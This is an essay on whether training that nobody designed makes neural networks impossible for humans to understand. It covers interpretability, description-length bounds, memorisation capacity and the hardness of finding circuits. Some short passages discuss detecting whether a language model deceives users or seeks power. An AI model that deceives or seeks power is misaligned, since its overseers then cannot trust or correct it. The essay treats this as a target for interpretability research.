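# Does opaque training make a neural network impossible for humans to understand?

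## The argument from unexplained training to an incomprehensible system

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers that no person chose. Such networks recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins and play Go. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of these numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers in many small steps to reduce the program's error on a body of data. The people who ran the training then have a program that works, but they usually don't know how it works. Their not knowing isn't enough to show that the system is too complex for humans to understand, though many people conclude that it is. How much more is needed to support that conclusion depends on what "understand" means.

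### How training sets the weights

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which computes a single number from its inputs. It multiplies each input by a number of its own, a weight, and adds up the results. (Most neurons then apply some simple further rule, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, which makes no difference below.)

Suppose a neuron with two weights has to predict a café bill from the number of pastries and the number of coffees. A pastry costs $4 and a coffee $2, but the program doesn't contain these prices. The weights start at arbitrary values, say 2 for pastries and 1 for coffees. The first bill in the data is $8 for one pastry and two coffees. The neuron's output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, which is too low.

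Training measures the error as the squared difference, (4 − 8)² = 16, and then works out the slope for each weight, which is how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Calculus gives the slope as twice the output minus the correct answer, 2 × (4 − 8), times the weight's input. That is 2 × (−4) × 1 = −8 for the pastry weight and 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16 for the coffee weight. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the error. One update moves each weight in the direction opposite to its slope, by a small fraction of the slope, here 0.05. The pastry weight goes from 2 to 2.4 and the coffee weight from 1 to 1.8. The output for the same bill is now 2.4 + 3.6 = 6, and the squared error has dropped from 16 to 4.

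With enough varied bills, the weights settle near 4 and 2, and anyone can read the prices off them. If the data held only the first bill, repeated, they would settle at 2.8 and 2.6 instead. Those weights give exactly $8 for that order but the wrong total for any order without two coffees per pastry. The two neurons behave identically on the one bill in the data, so someone has to look at the weights or try other orders to tell them apart.

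A large network applies the same kind of update to all its weights. Its neurons are arranged in layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and the last layer gives the answer. In Scientific American's example, the first layer receives a picture and the last outputs "cat" or "dog". The arithmetic is no more advanced than in the café example, but a weight in a middle layer multiplies the output of one unlabelled neuron on its way to another, instead of belonging to something with a name, like a pastry.

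The owner of a trained network can read its code and every weight, and can record every activation, meaning the numbers that the units produce while they process a particular input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that few sciences start from such a position, with exact measurements, perfectly repeatable experiments, and the ability to change any number inside the system and watch what happens. But the owner lacks an account of why these weights produce this behaviour. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, gives an example in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). If a language model reliably writes "apple" after a certain prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it does not write "banana" might take decades of work. When an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, by contrast, its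 designers can usually find the reason fast. The "decades" are Byrnes's judgement, not a measurement, but the contrast with aeroplanes is hard to dispute.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it works on the assumption that the learned weights implement algorithms, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. In this field, a feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own computation, that the network represents internally. A circuit is a set of connected units or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives an early example from networks that classify pictures. Researchers found neurons that respond to wheels and a neuron that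 responds to cars. They then found that the car neuron combines evidence of wheels in the lower part of the car with other visual signals. The wheel and the car are features, and the connected neurons form a circuit.

### From "grown, not built" to "beyond us"

People usually convey this with a slogan. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the work to raising a plant. The gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, titled chapter 2 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares likened the process to growing an organism. In October 2026 the newsletter Hyperdimensional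 called the slogan a truism and agreed that it is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the most exact version: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

The argument is that humans cannot understand a neural network because no one designed its inner workings and no one can say what training put there. Some people who start from these premises don't reach that conclusion. In an excerpt from his book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright says only that networks are hard to understand and therefore hard to predict. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that networks were black boxes nobody could open, but he rejects it and would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

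Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, went further than most in an October 2024 talk for the Future of Life Institute. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he said that he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though researchers might find interesting clues. He hoped instead that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be broken down into interpretable parts. In the quoted remark, he does not explain the fundamental reasons, which might involve very different obstacles in the networks, the methods for studying them or the researchers themselves.

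Few writers insist more than Yudkowsky and Soares on how little anyone understands neural networks, but their pessimism is about the present state of knowledge and the time available. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page of the book's online companion, they answer "No." They contrast today's networks with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant, because they put each one in for a purpose. Interpretability, they guess, is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Yet in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, also in the companion, they reject the idea that intelligence is unintelligible in principle, and add that even ChatGPT, messy as it is, might be understood someday.

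In a 2016 workshop talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni objected to pessimism about understanding networks, biological and artificial, which he called the "mysterian" view. He was surprised to hear it from people who plainly understood an enormous amount about the systems they studied. It also troubled him because, if it were true, it would bode ill for ever finding out what networks learn. The researchers' knowledge counts against the claim that they understand nothing. It counts less against the slogan's defenders, who say that researchers understand the architecture and the training rule but not the result. Yarkoni's worry about what would follow is a reason to hope that the mysterians are wrong, but it isn't evidence against their view.

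Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose raised a later objection in the 2023 essay that Byrnes was answering. They called neural networks "white boxes" and brains "black boxes" because engineers can observe and modify everything in a network. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, replied that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them, though he too thought that people could probably close it. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, because the argument was about control. He said that an optimiser with access to the weights can steer a system better than one without, even if its user has no idea how the system works inside. The café neuron illustrates this, since the update improved both weights without using the prices. If Pope is right, incomprehension may matter less than people fear, but his argument doesn't settle whether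 the system is incomprehensible.

### Four meanings of "we cannot understand it"

Much of this disagreement comes from one sentence doing several jobs. "We cannot understand it" may mean any of the following.

1. The network is unexplained so far.
2. No short description of it exists. Mathematicians make this precise with description length, or Kolmogorov complexity: the number of bits in the shortest complete description of an object.
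3. No feasible search finds an explanation, even if there is one to find.
4. Human minds could not grasp an explanation if somebody gave them one.

Claim 1 describes the state of research, and it is mostly true for large networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, reports that researchers have explained a few narrow behaviours in small models. It also describes a "substantial gap" between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and explaining reasoning or deception in the largest systems. The other three claims are about what is possible, and none follows from claim 1.

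Something can be unexplained and still be understandable. Suppose a file contains a million digits that look like noise but are in fact the digits of π from the billionth place onward. The file is unexplained until somebody notices this, even though a very short description of it exists. Finding that description by trying every short program would be hopeless, but a schoolchild can follow it once told. A telephone directory, by contrast, has no description much shorter than itself that reproduces all its numbers, yet people understand it because every entry works in the same way. A short description isn't necessarily a clear one, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original and does not obviously help anyone understand it.

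One way to get from "unexplained" to "no short description" is to add the premise that researchers would have found a short description by now if one existed. The strength of that premise depends on how hard they have looked. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 percent as many people as the work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 percent of the funding. If a search that small fails in a young field, the failure may be only weak evidence that no short description exists. The better arguments for claim 2 reason instead from what the network has to do or how it is likely to do it. One starts from Go, where nobody knows a compact way to write down how good a position is. Another is Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt about language models, which are so large that the machinery behind a single behaviour might lie in a thousand different places. These arguments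 may succeed, but they would apply equally to a network whose weights an engineer had all typed in by hand, so they don't depend on training being opaque.

Claim 3 requires the premise that every method of looking for an explanation would have to search through too many possibilities, including methods that use exact access to the weights or a record of training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that no feasible general procedure finds the best explanation for every network, every kind of data and every purpose. Even if they are right, a procedure could still succeed on the particular networks people train, on data full of regularities.

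Claim 4 holds only if the network's behaviour depends on "alien concepts", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as concepts that nobody could translate into human terms. Some concepts that a machine uses and humans don't yet understand may be merely unfamiliar, and people could learn them with effort or a good translation. An alien concept that had no influence on the output would not make the network's behaviour harder to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose an opposing conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle allows people plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools, since nobody can hold even an ordinary operating system in mind at once without help. Ayonrinde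 and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for the conjecture, and the class of intelligences it covers has yet to be defined, so the optimistic view also relies on an unproved premise.

History also gives a reason not to move too quickly from "unexplained" to "inexplicable". Yudkowsky and Soares recall vitalism, the belief that chemistry and physics could never account for life. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought that biologists were coming round to a "vital principle". Claims of this type have a poor record in the natural sciences. Some limits in mathematics are permanent, but those limits have been proved, and the inference from "unexplained" to "inexplicable" has no such proof behind it.

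### A process and its product

The claim that training is opaque describes how a network comes about, but the argument depends on reading it as a description of the network itself. A process can be easy to understand when its product is not, and vice versa.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. At each step, a cell turns black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. Otherwise it turns white. That rule fully describes the process, yet Matthew Cook proved, in work published in 2004, that with a suitable starting row Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general method can therefore determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. For some rows, one can only run the rule and watch, perhaps forever. The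 example again separates two of the four claims, because the rule, the starting row and the number of steps completely describe any row the automaton reaches, but this description may give no shortcut to the answer, even when the starting row is simple and the description is short.

The heart, by contrast, is easier to understand than the process that shaped it. Natural selection has no plan and leaves no design documents, and nobody could reconstruct the countless births and deaths involved. Yet it is clear how the heart pumps. Its muscular chambers contract in sequence, and valves keep the blood from flowing back. William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood in 1628, partly by calculating that the heart expels more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains. Physicians therefore understood the heart reasonably well for more than two centuries before Darwin published *On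 the Origin of Species* in 1859, while knowing nothing of how it had evolved.

A neural network arguably resembles a brain more than a heart. But natural selection produced both organs, and physiologists understand the heart far better, so the brain's origin in blind search cannot explain why it is harder to understand. Human construction doesn't guarantee understanding either. Hyperdimensional notes that people built working steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them.

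The slogan is still somewhat informative. When engineers design a machine part by part, they start with a purpose for each part, so anyone who wants an explanation can ask them or read their notes. Training removes this easy source of explanations, and, as Amodei remarks, nothing in the process favours results that humans can read. Both facts make it more likely that a network will stay unexplained for a while and that finding an explanation will take real work, but they don't show whether that work would succeed.

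### Understanding one property and understanding everything

All four claims are also ambiguous about what the explanation has to cover. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an ancient philosopher watching logs burn. No two logs burn alike, and the embers fly off in every direction. The philosopher might be right, even now, to conclude that nobody would ever predict which splinter becomes the first ember to drift west, but it would have been a grave mistake to conclude that nobody would ever understand fire. Amodei lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and cellular automata.

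The same holds for machines that people design. A car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, and a description of its gears predicts precisely how they turn while the teeth interlock, but not what happens once the teeth wear down. We still understand differentials, because it is clear where the description stops applying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one never interprets a neural network as such, only a network at a given scale of precision. An explanation that reproduced every output to the last decimal place would have to include every accident of training as well as any general method the network had learned. Claim 2, which concerns complete descriptions, could therefore be true of a network whose important behaviour has a short explanation.

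The difficulty remains, because answering some questions about a single property requires understanding the whole system. Researchers may be able to explain how a model adds two numbers by describing one circuit. If they ask whether it ever deceives its users, finding one mechanism for deception is enough to answer yes, but to answer no they have to know that there is no such mechanism in the parts nobody has examined. Similarly, a physician who understands how hearts pump still has to examine a patient before ruling out a defect. Amodei hopes for a scan that would detect tendencies to lie or to seek power, and ruling out those tendencies would also require understanding the whole model.

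## Mathematical arguments about how short an explanation can be

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the fullest case that no short description of a capable network exists. They were mainly advising neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead of how a finished brain computes, and they used artificial networks as their example. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines in a course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody they knew felt that they understood how it tells a cat from a dog.

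### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least so far, people have needed a compact description of something before they could meaningfully understand it. Tic-tac-toe has such a description, since a player can avoid losing any of its 255,168 possible games by following three rules. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position at a glance. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, but Lillicrap and Kording think any short list of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal. Image recognition looked similar. Researchers had shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people still couldn't make sense of the shrunken networks.

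They attribute all this to the amount of detail in the world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No formula generates these facts, and people know such things about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. A network that performs as well as a person must contain comparable knowledge, so a broadly capable system should be hard, perhaps impossible, to compress. It should also be harder to compress than a Go program or an image classifier, since people can do both jobs and the system would have to match them at both.

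One reply is that physicists can't list the state of every molecule in a gas either, yet temperature and pressure summarise what matters. Lillicrap and Kording answer that gas molecules are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a rough summary might predict something limited, such as eye movements, but deny that a compact summary could do what the brain does in a world that has no compact summary. This is a good argument against hoping to replace a network with a few equations, but it doesn't affect summaries that only predict one property.

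They also qualify their claims, calling the world only "arguably" incompressible and allowing that somebody may yet invent an intermediate language in which people can describe what networks do. They say a network trained on ImageNet might one day be understandable, and that researchers who doubt this may want to look for a proof. They also think it possible that a superhuman AI will understand such a network but humans never will.

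The examples are weaker than the general argument. A huge number of possible games is little evidence that a long explanation is needed. Nim, in which players take counters from heaps, has unlimited positions, yet its winning rule fits in one sentence (a player should leave heap sizes that, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in every column). The figure of 100,000 numbers is not a proven minimum either. It is roughly what compression methods had achieved by 2019, and Lillicrap and Kording cite a possible exception. At 16 bits each, 100,000 numbers take up 200 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a short novel. Since people can read a novel, something other than length must make the shrunken networks unreadable.

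### The shortest description of a trained network

Description length gives "compact" an exact meaning. The description length of a file x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in a chosen programming language that prints x and stops. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because a single translator program can convert every program in the first language into the second.

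Most files have no description much shorter than themselves. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues give a version of the standard counting argument for this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). There are 2ⁿ files of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program prints at most one file. So fewer than one in a thousand of these files has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

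A file of trained weights isn't a random pick from all possible files, though, because a program produced it. If that program gives exactly the same weights every time, then

K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seed + a constant.

The seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator. The bound holds because the code, data and seed together form a program that runs the training and prints the resulting weights. The constant covers whatever the fixed programming language needs to run the code.

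Most training runs don't quite meet the condition, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, since each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. Processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same recipe gives slightly different weights on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, Open-1B, trained with the order of every sum fixed and every random number tied to a position in the run. Anyone can replay its training step by step on an ordinary computer and compare it with the published run bit for bit.

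Open-1B's dimensions let us put numbers into the bound. It learned from 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a vocabulary of 128,256.

| Item | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Weights: 1.61 billion numbers of 16 bits | 25.8 billion |
| Training text, listed token by token | 6.8 trillion |
| Training text, compressed | about 1.5 trillion |
| Training code, allowing a generous 10 megabytes | 80 million |
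| Seed: the number 42 | 6 |

The compressed figure assumes incremental coding. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Ollivier and Blier, 2018) used this kind of method to show that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits needed to encode their parameters are counted. The sender and receiver train identical copies of the network as the text is transmitted, so the weights don't have to be sent. A token takes fewer bits if the network gave it a higher probability in advance. Open-1B's training error corresponds to about 3.8 bits per token.

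The recipe gives a useful bound only for someone who already has the data. That person needs just the code and the seed, which together are about 0.3 percent as long as the weights. Anyone else also needs the text, which even when compressed is nearly sixty times as long as the weights, so listing the weights is shorter.

A network that generates its own data has a short recipe even without that proviso. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any human. With a fixed random seed and exact arithmetic, a description of the network's weights would be hardly longer than its training code. Lillicrap and Kording use Go systems as their main example of something incompressible, but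 one of the systems they cite also learned without human games, so it is highly compressible in the strict sense.

But this kind of short description explains almost nothing. Someone who has only the recipe for Open-1B and wants to know why the model gives a certain answer must first repeat 28 days of computation on 48 processors. They would then have the same weights everyone else already had, still unexplained. Lillicrap and Kording value recipes because engineers can alter them to build new systems. That is a real form of understanding, but of how to train a model rather than of how the trained model works.

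### Long lists and tangled computations

A description can be short and still useless, so compactness isn't sufficient for understanding. Perfect play at Go has a very short description: follow every possible continuation to the end, then choose the move that guarantees the best result. This is easy to understand, but no computer could ever finish it. Lillicrap and Kording avoid the problem by asking for an instantaneous judgement of a position, but description length doesn't limit how long a computation can take. A more extreme example is the pseudorandom generator used in cryptography, a short program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits. The program and key together are a short description of the output, yet cryptographers conjecture that, for good generators, no feasible test can tell the output from coin flips without the key.

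Compactness isn't necessary for understanding either. A million random seven-digit numbers in a telephone directory take up about 23 million bits and almost certainly have no noticeably shorter description. But the entries don't depend on one another, so a reader can check any entry without looking at the others, and a misprint in one leaves the rest correct. In a good pseudorandom generator, by contrast, changing one bit of the key scrambles the whole output.

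Description length combines how many separate facts a system contains with how much its parts depend on one another, though the two matter very differently to a person trying to understand it. Finzi and colleagues draw a similar distinction with a measure they call epiplexity. It is roughly the size of the best model of some data that an observer with limited computing time can use, leaving out whatever still looks random to that observer. Researchers can estimate it from how a network's error falls during training. A configuration file full of random access keys contains a lot of information but has almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn. The source code of an algorithm, or a set of animal photographs, has far more epiplexity. High epiplexity shows where there is structure that needs explaining, but it doesn't make something incomprehensible, since a good textbook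 would have plenty of it too.

Lillicrap and Kording's evidence includes both kinds of complexity. Their facts about balloons are like entries in a directory, because there are a great many of them and no formula replaces them, but each is easy to understand alone. Go is closer to a tangle, because the value of one stone depends on the stones around it and on what both players could do next. The balloon facts are good evidence that a capable network's complete description must be long, but poor evidence that people couldn't understand it. Go might support that stronger conclusion, even though a Go network can have a short recipe.

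However, a network may encode simple facts without storing them in separate places. Thousands of facts could share the same weights, and the network also has to combine them to answer a question. Whether it stores its facts about balloons in anything like separate entries is an empirical question.

### How many facts fit in the weights

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much small language models can memorise by training them on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The team compared the number of bits in the dataset with the number needed to encode it using the trained model's predictions, and counted the difference as memorised. They then enlarged the dataset until the memorised total stopped growing. This maximum was roughly proportional to the size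 of the model, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the model could memorise.

The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar random-data test on another family of models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits from experiments with invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports about 2 bits, for small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model. That result is a lower bound, in part because the training was short and the measure excludes partly learned strings.

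If these rates carry over to Open-1B, it could memorise between 1.3 and 5.8 billion bits. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the length of its weights, so the size of the file overstates how many arbitrary facts it can hold. The higher figure is also only about 0.4 percent of the compressed training text. The model therefore has to drop most of the detail in that text, and where it predicts new text well, it must rely on patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual samples until their capacity was full. As the data grew further, the models memorised less of those samples and began to learn reusable patterns.

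These experiments give a rough limit on the number of facts but provide little evidence about tangles. Random strings are the directory case by design. The reusable patterns are harder to assess because a count of bits doesn't distinguish short general rules that people could learn from intricate computations that they could not follow.

### Theorems about complete explanations

More recent work has tried to turn the argument from compactness into theorems. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and proves that a significantly simpler one must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model's function, so the model would be equally simple. The theorem doesn't limit how rare or trivial the disagreement is, so an explanation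 could be right about every input anyone would ever type and still disagree with the model on some other input.

Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions, which assign yes or no to each input by a coin toss. According to the theorem, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is almost always wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because a description that copies 60 percent of the table and answers "no" everywhere else is wrong on only about 20 percent. The counting in the proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18 percent of the table. Either way, a random function is a poor model of a trained network, because its answers to old inputs don't help predict its answer to a new one, and trained networks are useful because they can handle new inputs.

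Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the complexity of the world back in. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute from it the probability Q(y|x) that the model gives to any answer y to a question x. Anyone who has such an explanation can specify a particular answer with about −log₂ Q(y|x) further bits, since probable answers get short codes. The explanation and the code together therefore describe the answer, and they cannot be shorter than its shortest description. Leaving out small terms,

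−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y|x),

where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer when given the question. If the right answers are complex and the model is good, which makes the first term small, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

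For a single answer, this inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer itself, because a program can simply print the answer, which keeps C(y|x) close to the answer's length or below it. The same reasoning gives a stronger bound when one explanation must cover many independent answers. If a model reliably gives a million unrelated telephone numbers, no complete explanation of it can be much shorter than 23 million bits. But that explanation could be a list of the numbers, like a telephone directory, which is easy to understand despite its length.

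Suzuki and Wang assume that nobody can interpret an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. They calculate that a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights of Open-1B would take more than six years. The record for memorising the digits of π is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. They consider the objection that a long text might be regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, and reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent. Their reply covers repetition but not a text like a directory, whose contents are irregular even though its layout is regular. A person can understand how a directory works without reading all of it, let alone memorising it.

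### Irreducible computation

Stephen Wolfram argues that training tends to produce networks with no simple explanation. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it does than to carry out every step. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he trained very simple stand-ins for neural networks, made of grids of cells that each followed one of two fixed rules. He switched the rule of one randomly chosen cell at a time and kept each change that didn't make the result worse. One task was to produce a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. Most of the many solutions this procedure found looked intricate, with no mechanism that he could identify. A person can solve the same problem by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but the random changes normally missed that solution.

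He compares the result of training to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, which stands even though there is no deeper theory of its pattern. In his view, training finds irreducible computations that happen to work, so people shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of a trained network. He also thinks networks would lose much of their power if they were forced to be understandable.

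The experiments are suggestive, but Wolfram infers irreducibility from how complicated the pictures look and doesn't prove it for any trained system. Irreducibility also matters less than it seems to for a single input, because anyone who wants to know what the 24-layer Open-1B will do with a given prompt can run it. It matters more for questions about all possible inputs, because nobody can run them all. Wolfram also leaves what he calls a loophole, which is that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", much as a gas has simple bulk behaviour despite the chaos of its molecules. He considers it uncertain whether the pockets inside networks will match anything people care about.

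In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such pockets in the 256 simplest cellular automata, a family that includes Rule 110. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and searched for a new rule that would predict the coarse cells without using the lost detail. They found one for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random, but if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink from both ends. They found no such rule for the other 16, perhaps only because they ran out of computing power.

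This success rate can't be used as a forecast for neural networks, because all the cells of an automaton follow the same rule, whereas each neuron has its own weights. Lillicrap and Kording's reply to the gas analogy therefore applies here too. Also, no one has shown that Rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld avoid this second problem with an automaton whose cells each carry a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, and the digits follow Rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, yet its digits are predictable, so a system can be irreducible in detail and still have a predictable summary.

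Rule 110 also has a simple property that nobody designed into it. After the starting row, it never produces five neighbouring cells, numbered 1 to 5, coloured white, black, white, black, white. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes white only if, in the previous row, it and both its neighbours were black, or it and its right-hand neighbour were white. Cell 3 could therefore have become white in two ways. If cells 2, 3 and 4 were all black, then cell 1 had a black right-hand neighbour and could become white only if it was black too. But then cells 1, 2 and 3 were all black, so cell 2 would become white, and in the pattern it is black. If cells 3 and 4 were white instead, then cell 5 had a white left-hand neighbour and could become white only if it was already white. But then cells 4 and 5 were both white, so cell 4 would become white, and in the pattern it is also black.

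That proof covers every possible starting row of a system whose behaviour no general method can predict. Engineers could give Open-1B a similar guarantee by adding a final step that deletes a certain word from every output. The complete description of the model would be no shorter, but one line would explain why the word never appears. A lower bound on the length of a network's complete description therefore doesn't limit how short an explanation of one property can be, even a property that matters for safety. But whether there is a short explanation of why a given model never deceives its users depends on the model and on what counts as deception, and even if there is one, finding it could be very hard.

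## Mathematical results on how hard explanations are to find

One way to find out which neurons a network uses for a particular task is to test every possible group, switching off the rest each time. Four neurons form 15 groups, which a person could test by hand in a few minutes. Three hundred neurons form about 10⁹⁰ groups, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even small language models have far more neurons than that, so researchers need shortcuts. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, can sometimes show that no shortcut works for every network.

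### Searching for the smallest circuit

One example is a network with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its middle layer has four neurons, which replace negative results with zero.

| Neuron | Computes | Weight in the final total |
|---|---|---|
| A | x − y | 1 |
| B | y − x | 1 |
| C | x + y | 1 |
| D | x + y − 1 | −2 |

The network outputs 1 if the final total is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For x = 1 and y = 0, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. When both inputs are 1, the total is 0 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 0.

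A sufficient circuit is a group of neurons that reproduces the network's output when all the others are switched off. Six of the 15 groups are sufficient, including A with B and C with D. Adding C to A and B breaks the circuit, because the total for two 1s rises to 2, but adding D as well makes it work again. So someone who adds or removes one neuron at a time can't count on getting steadily closer to a sufficient circuit.

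*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) formally defines many such searches as computational problems. It covers multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks like this one that are also components of the networks behind chatbots. Each problem gives the searcher all the weights and asks for neurons with a certain property, either for particular inputs or for every possible input.

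| What somebody wants to find | For particular inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | Hard | Harder still |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| At most k neurons that change the output to another input's when they take on their activations from that input | Hard | Hard |
| At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
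| A sufficient circuit of any size, plus one neuron whose removal breaks it | Feasible | Open |
| Neurons that respond to every example in one set and to none in another | Feasible | Open |

A method is "feasible" if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A problem is "hard" (NP-hard) if a feasible method for solving it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are feasible to check, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists. The proofs mostly translate a problem known to be hard into a network, so that finding the circuit would solve the original problem.

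A circuit that has to work for every input is harder to find because even checking a candidate is hard. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations to check. In the example, C alone gives the right output when x = 1 and y = 0 but the wrong output when both are 1. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one dataset often fail on other inputs.

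Finding a small sufficient circuit is generally infeasible even if the network is shallow, the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest, or the method can occasionally give a wrong answer. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so researchers can't easily tell whether there are enough of them for a random search to find one quickly. Narrower questions can be feasible to answer. For a given input, researchers can check whether the output stays the same no matter which few neurons are removed from a chosen set, provided the set is small.

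A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential is also easy to find. If the output with every neuron off differs from the network's, one can switch neurons off one by one until the output changes. For x = 1 and y = 0, switching off A and then B leaves a total of 1, and switching off C as well brings it to 0. C and D are therefore a sufficient circuit for that input, and C is essential to it. D is superfluous here, but the method doesn't reveal that. A well-known automated technique removes components one at a time if the effect on behaviour is small, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why its results are often useful but tend to include superfluous components and to fail on new inputs.

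All the hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no feasible method succeeds on every network, assuming theorists are right that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution. But the networks on which a method fails might be ones that somebody designed to defeat it. In practice, computer programs can solve many hard logic puzzles, and the search for a small sufficient circuit for particular inputs can be efficiently converted into such a puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues allow that training might produce networks with a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often give conflicting circuits. This evidence is indirect, because a poor method can also do badly on an easy problem.

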